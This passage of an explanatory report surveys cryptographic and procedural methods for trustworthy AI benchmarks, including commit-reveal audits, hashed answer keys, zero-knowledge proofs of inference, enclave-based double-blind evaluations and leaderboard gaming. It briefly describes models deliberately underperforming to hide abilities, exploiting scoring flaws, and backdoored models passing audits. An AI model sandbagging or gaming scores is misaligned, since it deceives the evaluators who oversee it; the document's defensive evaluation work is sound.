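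Hidden attempts also make penalties less effective. Karamuk and colleagues consider an organiser that wants to hide one bad question and cares only about its average gain. With a 10% sample, a penalty of nine times the gain from cheating is enough to deter it. If the organiser can secretly make five attempts, the penalty has to be 99,999 times the gain.

NoCherry therefore lets an organiser register only one commitment under each name. A name consists of the organiser's public key, a label for the series of audits and a sequence number. People relying on the audit decide beforehand which name to check and which servers must issue receipts. If at least one of those servers is honest, it will refuse a second commitment under the same name, and that commitment can't get all the required receipts.

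An organiser could still see a bad sample, claim that a server had failed and ask to start again under a new name. To prevent this, the people relying on the audit ask every required server what it registered under the old name. If they find a commitment with the organiser's signature, the organiser must complete that audit or fail it. The organiser can use a new name only if every server answers and none has a registration under the old one.

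An honest organiser can also fail this rule. In one set of tests, 14 of 140 submissions didn't reach all three servers in time, but only when Karamuk and colleagues deliberately spread the arrivals over 2.5 seconds or more. They haven't measured delays over the wider internet. Using a later beacon round for the selection would give organisers more time.

The name rule doesn't stop someone from posing as a different organiser, because anyone can freely create a new key. The protocol therefore has to rely on an outside check of identity. The first planned use is a video benchmark that several institutions will run together, and each institution will join by invitation and have one identity.

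The NoCherry software is public, and its documentation lists a command-line tool, a server and an interactive demonstration. When Karamuk and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody had deployed the version it describes for real audits. They leave measurements from the video benchmark to future work.

### What a fair draw leaves open

NoCherry's guarantee covers only the questions that the organiser committed. It can't show that they are the right questions or that the organiser left none out. An organiser could commit 1,000 good questions and test models on a different set. The video benchmark will reduce this risk by having institutions commit the test cases and the models' responses, then reveal them together. Someone outside the protocol still has to confirm that the list of questions is complete, just as election officials check that a ballot list includes every ballot before auditors draw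 a sample.

A test can also be unfair even when each of its questions is sound. Wohnig and colleagues cite Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions whose organisers kept only those that five specific models had failed. This puts those five at a disadvantage against any new model of equal ability. A random sample of the questions could look faultless without revealing how the organisers chose them.

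Karamuk and colleagues also point out that drawing a bad question exposes it only if reviewers recognise the fault. If they recognise each bad question with probability q, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − pq)^k. With a 10% sample and ten bad questions, reviewers who notice half of the faults will find at least one 40% of the time instead of 65%. Perfect reviewers would have the same 40% chance with a 5% sample. Reviewers may notice far fewer faults in questions as hard as those in FrontierMath.

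Finally, a hash can show that a question hasn't changed since a certain date, but not whether a developer has seen it. The question's author could have sent it to a friend at an AI company, or copied it from a textbook that was already in the training data. An organiser that registers its questions before a model's release can prove that it didn't write them to suit that model, but registering them early also gives them more time to leak. OpenAI has access to part of FrontierMath, for example, and a hash of those problems would be the same whether or not OpenAI had seen them.

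## Can answers stay secret and still be checked in public?

An organiser can publish its questions and keep the answers secret if outsiders can check an answer without learning it. It can publish a hash of each correct answer, which works when the answer can be written in only one way and is hard to guess. Or it can ask developers for a zero-knowledge proof that they have a correct answer, which works when a program can check the answer. Either way, outsiders can read and criticise every question, which they can't do with a sealed exam. But neither method shows that a model found the answer.

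### Publishing hashed answers

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed publishing hashed answers for tests of dangerous knowledge, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. An ordinary answer key on these topics would itself be a guide for attackers. Websites have a similar problem with passwords, so they store only a hash of each password and compare it with the hash of whatever the user types. A benchmark of this kind, which Bricman calls a hashmark, works as follows:

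1. Several experts write questions with short answers. They hash each answer together with its question, and send the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions without the hashes. The experts answer the ones they are confident about and hash those answers in the same way.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes differ.
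4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes.
5. A developer gives the questions to its model, hashes the replies and counts the matches.

The auditor never sees the answers, so it can't leak them or check whether they're correct. If the experts make the same mistake, their hashes match, the question stays in the benchmark, and a correct answer from a model counts as wrong. Outsiders might notice that several strong models give the same non-matching answer, but they would need one of the experts to tell them the expected answer.

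The answer also needs one exact spelling, because any change gives a completely different hash. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, but the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Bricman suggests asking for a chemical's standard name or its SMILES code, which writes a molecule as a line of text. Even SMILES needs a rule for choosing one spelling, since CCO and OCC both describe ethanol. Without that rule, two experts who gave the same answer in different spellings would appear to disagree, and the auditor would throw out a good question.

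### Guessing the answer

An ordinary commitment protects a short message with a secret salt. A hashmark can't use one, because everyone must be able to hash a candidate answer and compare the result with the published hash. The question acts as a public salt, which prevents an attacker from hashing a list of chemical names once and looking up the answers to every question in the resulting table (a rainbow table attack). The attacker can still hash the whole list separately for each question.

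Bricman's main defence is a slow hash, a function designed to take a lot of time and memory to compute. The table shows how long one processor core would take to try every possible answer to one question.

| Possible answers | Fast hash, a million per second | Slow hash, 0.1 seconds each | Slow hash, 1 minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | at once | 0.2 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 1,000 | at once | 100 seconds | 17 hours |
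| 1 million | 1 second | 28 hours | 1.9 years |
| 1 billion | 17 minutes | 3.2 years | 1,900 years |

The one-minute hash is Bricman's own example and uses the argon2id function with about 100 megabytes of memory. An honest developer would need about eight hours on one core to check 500 answers. An attacker with 1,000 cores could try a million possible answers in under 17 hours, or in 100 seconds if each hash took a tenth of a second. A yes-or-no answer takes at most two guesses, so no practical delay would protect it.

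The attacker also doesn't have to guess in random order, because a language model can list the most likely answers first. If the right answer is among its first 100 guesses, the attacker can break the one-minute hash in less than two hours. Bricman acknowledges that slow hashing and salting are the only defences against this, but argues that a model whose first 100 guesses include the answer already has some of the knowledge. That's fair, but a list of 100 guesses is much less useful than one confirmed answer, and the hash lets the attacker check which guess is right. The protection also weakens over time, because better models need fewer guesses and nobody can withdraw a published hash.

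Bricman considers revealing only how many answers are right, not which ones. This wouldn't do much to keep the answers secret, because an attacker could change one answer at a time and see whether the total falls.

### False scores and dangerous questions

Bricman lists several weaknesses unrelated to guessing. A developer can claim any score, high or low. A model may also withhold correct answers, and hashing its replies can't detect this. Someone could train a model to match the hashes, although this would be slow, and a wrong reply gives no hint of how close it was.

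The questions themselves may draw attention to dangerous subjects. Bricman suggests mixing in harmless ones, but then the score is less informative. If only 10% of the questions are dangerous, a model that scores 90% might have failed every dangerous one.

No later benchmark seems to have used hashmarks. *CapBencher*, a 2026 paper, protects answers without cryptography. The organiser writes questions with several correct answers and picks one as the key. For example, a question could ask for 2 + 3 plus either 0 or 1, so both 5 and 6 are correct, and the organiser tosses a coin to choose the key. On 100 such questions, a perfect model that has never seen the key would match it about 50 times. A score of 65 or more would be a strong sign that the key had leaked. This method detects leaks, but unlike a slow hash, it doesn't keep dangerous knowledge secret.

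### Proving that one holds an answer

*P^4Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues) replaces the hashed key with a proof from the model's developer. The organiser publishes the problems and a program that checks answers. The developer runs its model and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the program would accept the model's answer. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the answer.

P^4Bench uses two types of problem, discrete logarithms and satisfiability. A small discrete-logarithm problem is to find a number x such that 2^x leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. The answer is 7, because 2^7 is 128, which is 5 × 23 + 13. The checking program raises 2 to the secret power and compares the remainder with 13.

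Proving that an answer exists would be pointless here, since the organiser can choose numbers for which one always does. The developer has to prove that it knows the answer. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, gives a protocol by Claus Schnorr as a simple example of such a proof. In this case the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so multiples of 11 in the exponent don't matter. The protocol goes as follows:

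1. The prover picks a secret random number k, say 4, and sends the remainder of 2^4, which is 16.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. The prover computes k + cx, which is 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. It subtracts 22 and sends s = 3.
4. The verifier checks that 2^s and 16 × 13^c leave the same remainder. Both leave 8, so it accepts.

The reply doesn't reveal x, because the verifier doesn't know k. A cheating prover can guess the challenge in advance and choose its first message to fit, which works one time in 11. Real versions use numbers so large that guessing correctly is practically impossible, which also makes the Fiat-Shamir shortcut safe.

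Satisfiability problems ask for true-or-false values that meet a list of requirements. Suppose the requirements are "a or b", "not a, or c" and "not b, or not c". One answer is that a and c are true and b is false. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a program can check any answer with three equations:

- (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0
- a(1 − c) = 0
- bc = 0

The first equation holds only if a or b is 1, and the other two work the same way. If all three values were 1, the last equation would fail, because bc would be 1. A circuit here is a checking program made up only of additions and multiplications like these. Checking a list of 1,000 three-part requirements takes about 2,000 multiplications.

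Zhao and colleagues write the checks for both types of problem as circuits for a zk-SNARK, a general-purpose zero-knowledge proof that takes a single message. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) notes that such proofs are small and quick to verify. The developer proves that it holds values that satisfy every equation, without revealing those values.

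The proof is only as reliable as the circuit. If a programmer left out the third equation, a developer could get a proof accepted with all three values set to 1, and nobody would see the wrong answer. Setting up some zk-SNARKs also requires secret numbers, and anyone who keeps them can forge proofs. The proof should also include the developer's name, or a rival could copy the proof and submit it as their own.

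### Cost and evidence

*P^4Bench* states in its abstract that generating and verifying proofs is practical and that the framework can distinguish between leading models, but the abstract gives no timings, proof sizes or model scores.

*TrustRAG* (2026), another system, gives a rough idea of how long generating a proof takes. It uses Groth16, a common type of zk-SNARK, to prove that votes are valid, and each proof takes a few seconds. P^4Bench's circuits are different, so its times could be shorter or much longer. A few seconds would add little to the time a model spends on a hard problem.

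### Who has to know the answer first

A hashmark needs experts who already know the answers, since someone has to hash them. It therefore can't test a model on questions that nobody has solved, and if the experts are wrong about an answer, the answer key is wrong too.

P^4Bench needs only a problem with a checkable answer. With suitable numbers, an organiser can draw a discrete-logarithm problem at random and be certain that it has an answer without knowing what the answer is. If the random value comes from a public beacon, outsiders can also confirm that the organiser didn't build the problem around a known answer. Satisfiability is less convenient because a random list of requirements may have no solution. The organiser can guarantee one by choosing a solution first and building the requirements around it, but could then leak that solution.

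The two methods could also work together. A developer could prove in zero knowledge that it holds an answer matching a published hash, which would stop it from falsely claiming a high score on a hashmark. But a slow hash would take a lot of computation to check inside a circuit, and a fast one would make guessing easy.

A developer can prove that it has an answer, but this wouldn't verify a low score, because a missing proof doesn't show that its model failed. In tests of dangerous knowledge, a developer lying to understate what its model knows is more worrying than one lying to overstate it.

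### Which answers a circuit can check

Few subjects have answers that a circuit can check. Even within satisfiability, proving that a problem has no solution involves a whole chain of reasoning rather than one set of values. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) explains that an earlier protocol for such proofs needs a separate commitment for each intermediate step, so its memory use grows with the fully written-out proof. The paper reduces this memory use but says practical use is still some way off.

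Formal mathematics is the most promising extension. In *microLean and macroLean*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built zero-knowledge proofs that a mathematical proof is correct. They tried a small proof language of their own and an existing Lean checker running inside a zkVM, which is software that proves it ran a program correctly. Both worked, but current tools limited each approach. With better tools, a developer could show, before publishing a proof, that its model had proved an open conjecture. The same method might also work for some of the open research problems in Epoch AI's collection, whose solutions a computer can check.

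None of this applies to a summary or a legal argument. A circuit could run a small language model as a judge, but the proof would show only that this judge approved the answer.

### Who found the answer

A valid proof shows that the developer had a correct answer, but the answer may have come from a person or a conventional program. Conventional programs are a particular concern for satisfiability and discrete logarithms because programmers have spent decades writing solvers for them. For example, in *EnigmaForge*, a benchmark of logic puzzles (Eisner, 2026), a conventional solver given the puzzles in formal notation got a perfect score, while the best of 25 language models, which mostly had to work from stories and documents, completed about 80% of the tasks.

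Making the problems harder doesn't solve this. A standard method for discrete logarithms needs about as many steps as the square root of the number of possible answers, so a problem with a trillion possibilities takes roughly a million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. Even that problem would probably be very difficult for a language model without tools. If the numbers are too long for the best solvers, the model will almost certainly fail too. If the model can use tools, it can run a solver, and the benchmark then measures something closer to programming.

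Solvers also undermine the claim in the title of *P^4Bench* that the benchmark is "contamination-proof". Keeping the answers private stops them from entering training data by accident, but a developer can still download the problems, solve them with ordinary software and train its model on the results. Eisner instead generates new puzzles from random seeds, so there are no fixed answers to hide. He concedes that a developer could still train on the generator.

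Even when the model found the answer, the proof doesn't show how many attempts it took. Because the problems are checkable, the developer can test each reply privately and submit only one that works. A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. To rule out solvers, human help and hidden retries, the developer would have to prove how the answer was produced, including which model ran and on what input.

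## How can anyone know which model was tested and how it was scored?

The organiser of an online test usually sees only the text of the replies, so it can't tell what wrote them. It can compare them with replies from the claimed model, but a contestant can evade this check by switching models. A cryptographic proof for every reply is much stronger evidence, but it takes at least 40 times as much computing as the reply. Audits of recorded runs and hardware that signs a statement of what it ran need less computing but more trust. Scoring needs separate protection, because judges may mark an answer differently if they know who wrote it. They can prevent this by committing to their scores before they learn the names.

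### Answering through something else

A contestant could pass the questions to a stronger model or a person, or enter a version of its model that nobody else can use. In 2025, for example, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on the voting site LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) that differed from the one it released. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, conceded that the company had "fudged a little bit".

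Companies that sell access to models have the opposite temptation, to charge for an expensive model and answer with a cheap one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution and describes ways to hide it. A provider could recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model, or mix replies from both models at random. A contestant could send only the hardest questions to a stronger model.

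The table compares four remedies.

| Remedy | What it shows | Extra computing | What the organiser has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing replies | The replies resemble the claimed model's | Very little | That the contestant doesn't switch models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The committed weights produced the reply | About 40 to 95 times the normal run | The cryptography and the checking software |
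| Commit and audit | The opened parts of the run match the committed weights | 12–14% during generation, plus storage | That the unopened parts are honest too |
| Trusted execution environment | A genuine chip ran the stated software | Under 5% | The chip makers and often the cloud operator |

### Comparing replies with a reference copy

If the organiser has a trusted copy of the claimed model, it can send the same challenges to the copy and to the contestant, then test whether both sets of replies could come from the same model. *Trust from afar*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, measures how many challenges it takes to distinguish GPT-2, a small model from 2019, from altered versions of it. These included compressed models, models with further training, and models with a backdoor, which changes their behaviour only when a prompt contains a secret trigger.

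Detection depended more on the choice of challenges than on the type of alteration. One system that switched between models passed every challenge made of repeated tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), but a single mixed challenge exposed it. A backdoored model passed every ordinary kind of challenge, but one probe designed with the trigger in mind exposed it. An auditor seldom knows the trigger, so that result is less useful in practice.

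The main problem is that a contestant can run the genuine model during the audit and a different one during the contest, and adding more challenges doesn't solve it. *Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test can rule out this switch on its own, and proposes adding a zero-knowledge proof that ties each reply to a committed model.

The organiser can make switching models riskier by testing the contest replies themselves. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the replies. The method uses the claimed model to calculate how surprising each reply is. Legitimate differences in how providers run a model make the whole batch somewhat more or less surprising, so the method first corrects for this shift. It then counts the replies that still stand out and raises an alarm if there are too many.

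If a contestant sends 10% of its questions to another model, a random sample of 30 replies has a 96% chance of including at least one from that model. Detecting the substitution also requires distinguishing that reply from the contestant's own. This may be possible with a long explanation, but if the whole reply is "98", any two models that solve the problem will write the same thing.

### Proving every reply

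A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets the organiser check which model produced a reply without judging by the text. The contestant first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. With each reply, it then sends a proof that those weights produced the reply from the given prompt.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main steps. A language model mostly multiplies matrices, and each entry in the result is a sum of many products. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum of 2^n terms in n rounds, with one random challenge per round, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. For operations that aren't simple sums, the prover shows that every input-output pair it used is in a fixed table.

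The proof takes so long because it has to account for every intermediate value. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 600 billion of them for a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters.

The table gives reported speeds for four systems. The zkLLM figures come from Xia and colleagues, and the DeepProve figures come from the paper *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026). FlashProve is a research prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026.

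| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One A100 graphics processor | 2.6 | Yes |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | Ordinary server processors | 2.9 | Yes |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Ordinary server processors | 1.4 | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | One RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor | 44 | No |
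| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | One H100 graphics processor | 110 | Yes |

VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, according to an Anthropic figure cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number of tokens. Progress has clearly been fast, although the speeds are only roughly comparable because the hardware and security settings differ.

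A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and Solberg estimates that it costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. A test with 500 replies of that length would cost $32 and occupy one graphics processor for about 13 hours. Each proof is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check. FlashProve's overhead is higher, at 72 to 94 times, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Its proofs are smaller, at about 19 megabytes, and take 17 to 21 seconds to check.

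These proofs can also prevent the hidden retries that P^4Bench allows. Sable takes a value supplied by the client and derives from it the random numbers used to pick the model's words. Only one reply is then valid for each prompt and value, so running the model again doesn't help. But the organiser has to fix the whole prompt, because a contestant that can add its own instructions could reword them until the reply is right, or include the answer in them. If the model can use tools, their output also becomes part of the prompt, and a person could add help there.

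FlashProve proves less about each reply. By Solberg's account, it checks only one new token by default, doesn't check random sampling, and accepts replies that the provider cut short as if they were complete. Solberg is describing a rival system, but Infobae also reports that FlashProve requires deterministic output and handles at most 1,024 tokens. That is too few for most tests in which a model reasons at length.

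### Which version the proof covers

Models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 when it adds from left to right, but to 1,010 when it adds the two fours first. The order can change with the hardware and with how many requests the provider processes together. Sable and FlashProve therefore produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers.

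The whole-number version of a model behaves slightly differently from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B ranks the same token first as the original in 86.3% of positions. Its versions of two newer Qwen models scored up to 1.7 points lower than the originals on two standard benchmarks. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from an ordinary run matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number version at every token. A contestant therefore can't run its usual model in the contest and prove the replies afterwards. It has to compete with the whole-number version, and the score applies to that version.

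The proof also identifies the weights only by their commitment. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download it, compute Sable's commitment and check that the two match. A company with secret weights could commit to a special version built for the test. To show that its customers get the same model, it would have to give them proofs against the same commitment. Anthropic lists this among FlashProve's possible uses. Sable is unsuitable for secret weights because its proofs leak information about them, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them all.

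### Recording the run and auditing it later

CommitLLM (2026) avoids most of the cost by having the provider record its run and open parts of the record on request. Carrone, Kingston and colleagues developed it for open-weight models with the software company LambdaClass. The documentation for LambdaClass' *CommitLLM* describes the following steps:

1. The verifier downloads the public weights, computes one hash that fixes them all, and prepares some secret random numbers for its checks.
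2. The provider runs the model almost as usual, keeps a record of the intermediate values, and returns a short receipt with each reply. The receipt commits it to the record, the prompt, the model's settings, the random numbers used for sampling and the length of the reply.
3. The verifier picks some tokens and layers (the stages of the model's calculation), and the provider opens that part of the record.
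4. The verifier checks the opened values against the receipt and the public weights.

The verifier uses Freivalds' random check for the matrix multiplications. Because the weights never change, the verifier can multiply them by its random list once, in advance. Checking a layer that multiplies 8,192 numbers by a square table of weights then takes about 16,000 multiplications, compared with 67 million to repeat the layer. The random list has to stay secret, because a provider that knew it could construct a false result that passes.

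Recording slows generation by 12–14%, not counting the work of completing the commitment, which LambdaClass measures separately and describes as larger. The provider also has to store the records until the audit period ends. A routine audit of ten layers of Llama 70B takes about 1.3 milliseconds per token, so an organiser could check 500 replies of 1,000 tokens each in about 11 minutes, plus the time to transfer the records.

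The provider keeps its ordinary floating-point model, so the check is only approximate for one step, attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. In tests on two smaller models with more than 1,000 tokens of text, over 99.8% of the recomputed values were within one rounding step of the provider's, and the largest difference was nine steps. The verifier has to accept differences of this size, which gives a dishonest provider a little room to alter the calculation. Routine audits also check only a sample of the earlier tokens' stored values, and checking them all requires a deeper audit.

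*TOPLOC* describes a lighter record that uses 258 bytes per 32 tokens. A verifier that has the model can use this record for an approximate check of whether the provider ran the same one. In the published tests, the check detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

Providers with secret weights can't use CommitLLM, since the verifier needs the weights. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the provider publish a hash of its model and, with each reply, a commitment to the scores used to choose its tokens. This takes about a kilobyte per token. An auditor poses as an ordinary user and asks for a full proof only after receiving the reply, so the provider needs to prove only a few replies but can't tell in advance which ones.

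*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) saves work differently, by proving a random selection of layers within one reply, for models as large as Llama-2-70B. It does not claim that a small selection authenticates the whole run. A contestant could run the real model except at one layer, where it inserts values that lead to the answer it wants. A proof covering 8 of 80 layers would miss the altered layer 90% of the time.

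### Double-blind evaluation on sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, protects a run with hardware instead of a proof. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. When an enclave starts, it hashes every layer of its software and signs the result with these numbers, so outsiders can check what is running. It also encrypts its memory with a temporary key that even the computer's owner can't read.

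*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran safety benchmarks on Llama-3.1 in this way. On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps secret. The evaluators couldn't see them, and Google couldn't see the test prompts.

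Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, give the technical details. The model ran on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor that encrypts memory. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that manages both sides' material. The method works as follows:

1. Either side starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off but no other privileges.
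2. Each side asks for the signed hash of the software and compares it with the value it expects.
3. The model's owner sends in the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator sends in the prompts and its own code, all through encrypted connections.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. It may hide parts of its own code if the software confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
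5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The trial used two test sets. The first consisted of reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff at AVERI, an independent research institute for AI evaluation, encrypted them and graded the outputs. The second set, from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, concerned harmful content in that country's context. The trial is evidence that the procedure works but not that the model is safe, because the paper doesn't report the model's scores.

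Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, based on an earlier Nvidia report. They found that legal agreements and code review were a greater burden.

An enclave's guarantee depends on the chip maker and the cloud operator not colluding against the user. In this trial, Google was both the cloud operator and the owner of the model, and its services also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. The evaluators therefore had to trust the company they were testing, along with Intel and Nvidia. They also couldn't inspect all the code, because Gemini relied on proprietary parts that the team couldn't replace in time. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't fully rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash. A later trial could reduce the dependence on Google by using another company's cloud and an independent service to check the reports.

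The method was designed for confidentiality and only partly solves the substitution problem. The signed hash identifies the software, but Google supplied the weights, and the paper describes no check that Google's customers use the same weights. The enclave could also publish a salted commitment to the weights, but customers would need a way to compare it with the model that answers them.

### Scoring before seeing the names

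Pardasani and Singh tested whether LLM judges change their scores when told which model wrote an answer. Three models answered 58 questions, half of them factual and half about politics or preferences. Seven models, including those three, scored the answers once without the author's name and once with it, but no model scored its own answers. This gave 18 pairs of judge and author.

The table shows some of the largest changes. The p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the names made no difference.

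| Type of question | Judge | Author | Change when named | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, including reasoning | Qwen3 32B | GPT OSS 120B | +1.41 | 0.031 |
| Difficult reasoning only | Qwen3 32B | GPT OSS 120B | +2.40 | 0.055 |
| Preferences | GPT OSS 120B | DeepSeek V4 Pro | +4.27 | 0.043 |
| Politics | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT OSS 120B | +1.56 | 0.003 |
| Politics of computer chips only | GLM 5.1 | Sarvam M | +7.00 | 0.025 |

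Pardasani and Singh conclude that names hardly matter for factual questions, matter somewhat for difficult reasoning, and matter most for sensitive political topics. That's plausible, since a judge has more freedom when no answer is clearly right, but the evidence is weak. With 18 pairs, chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05 per type of question. A common correction for this requires a p-value below 0.0028, and the lowest in the study is 0.0033. Some comparisons also use very few questions, such as nine for Llama's political scores. Pardasani and Singh call the study a pilot and say it needs repeating on a larger scale.

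Blind marking is a sensible precaution even if the effect is small, but an organiser that claims to have marked blindly needs a way to prove it. Pardasani and Singh propose a commit-reveal protocol:

1. The judge receives an answer without its author's name and chooses a score.
2. It hashes the score with a secret salt and posts the hash to a blockchain, a shared log that no single participant can rewrite.
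3. Once the log contains the hash, the author reveals its identity.
4. The judge posts the score and salt. A program on the blockchain recomputes the hash and records the score if it matches.

They ran this on Anvil, which simulates a blockchain on a developer's own computer, so nobody has yet tried it among organisations that distrust one another. A real version would also need a rule for missing scores. Otherwise, a judge could refuse to reveal a high score after learning that the score went to a rival.

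The log shows that the judge set its score before the author's name was publicly announced, but someone could have told the judge the name privately. For an LLM judge, a proof of inference or a CommitLLM receipt could rule this out, because both tie the score to the exact prompt. Anyone who can read the prompt can check whether it contained the author's name.

Pardasani and Singh acknowledge that a judge might still recognise a model by its writing style, in which case hiding its name achieves little. An organiser could have another model rewrite every answer in a single style before the judges see it, but the rewriting might correct some mistakes and introduce others.

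## Which ways of gaming a competition would remain?

Even if every commitment and proof is valid, a developer can raise its score by entering many versions of a model, by learning from the scores it receives, or by training for the kind of question the organiser asks. A model can also deliberately do badly to hide its abilities, or earn points through a flaw in the scoring program. In all these cases the named model did answer the questions drawn for it, so the score is genuine but misleading. Organisers can limit most of these problems by changing the rules on entries, feedback and test design, but nobody has a reliable remedy for a model that deliberately does badly.

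### Entering many versions and publishing the best

Every measured score includes some luck. Suppose a developer enters ten models on a voting site, each with a true rating of 1200. After about 1,200 votes on evenly matched pairs, a model's measured rating typically differs from its true one by about 10 points. The highest measured rating of the ten will be about 1215 on average, and the highest of 27 would be about 1220. A developer that publishes only the highest rating therefore gains 15 or 20 points without faking anything. An organiser that redraws an audit sample until it looks good exploits luck in the same way.

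*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports extensive private testing on the voting site Chatbot Arena. The researchers tracked 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and another 16 on the site's separate image leaderboard. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 private models then made one public, and it ranked second.

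To test the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two copies' scores were within the stated margins of error, about 20 points each. That's correct, but a developer that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of error.

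The size of the benefit is less certain. In one passage, the paper by Singh and colleagues gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and in another, about 50 points from twenty. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. If the 3,000 old votes still count, 2,000 new ones would reduce an 11-point advantage only to about 7.

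This estimate covers only luck. When the versions really differ, private testing also shows the developer which one voters prefer, and fresh votes won't remove that advantage. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. It also says any developer can test as many versions as the site has room for. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that only a few developers seem to have known this.

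They recommend that the site publish every score, with no option to withdraw one, and allow perhaps three private versions per developer at a time. A public log of entries would help enforce both rules, though a developer could still enter versions under other names. A simpler way to remove the luck is to test the chosen version again on new questions and ignore the scores the developer used to choose it.

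### Learning from the scores

A contestant that sees a score after each attempt can learn something about the hidden answers. Suppose a test has 400 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant submits 100 lists of random guesses. The average list scores 50%, but the best will score about 56% by luck. The contestant can keep that list and change it further. Honest teams can do much the same by accident when they keep every model change that raises the score.

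Contestants can sometimes work out the hidden test labels from the scores a competition reports. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) describes doing this on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. The task was to sort medical images into three categories, and contestants could check their score on the 512 test images up to five times a day. Whitehill worked out all 512 labels from fewer than 100 scores, without training a classifier or even downloading the images. This gave him a perfect score and fourth place out of 848. He fell to 225th in the final ranking, which used a larger test set.

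Contestants could learn so much from the scores because Kaggle reported them to several decimal places. There are 3^512 possible sets of labels for the 512 images, so if a score could take only ten values, a contestant would need at least 245 scores to identify the right set with certainty. In a simulation where the site scored only a hidden quarter of the test, Whitehill recovered 93.6% of the labels in that quarter from scores with five decimal places, 59.4% with three, and 38.8% with one. Guessing would have given 33.3%.

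Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a stricter limit in *The Ladder*. If a new score beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, their method announces the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. For example, suppose the margin is one percentage point and a team's best error rate is 20%. If its next model has an error rate of 19.5%, the leaderboard still shows 20%. If the model after that has an error rate of 18.3%, the leaderboard shows 18%.

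Because each new announcement requires an improvement of about a point, a team can get only about 100 of them, however many models it submits. Blum and Hardt use this to prove that the error of the displayed score grows no faster than

(log k / n)^(1/3)

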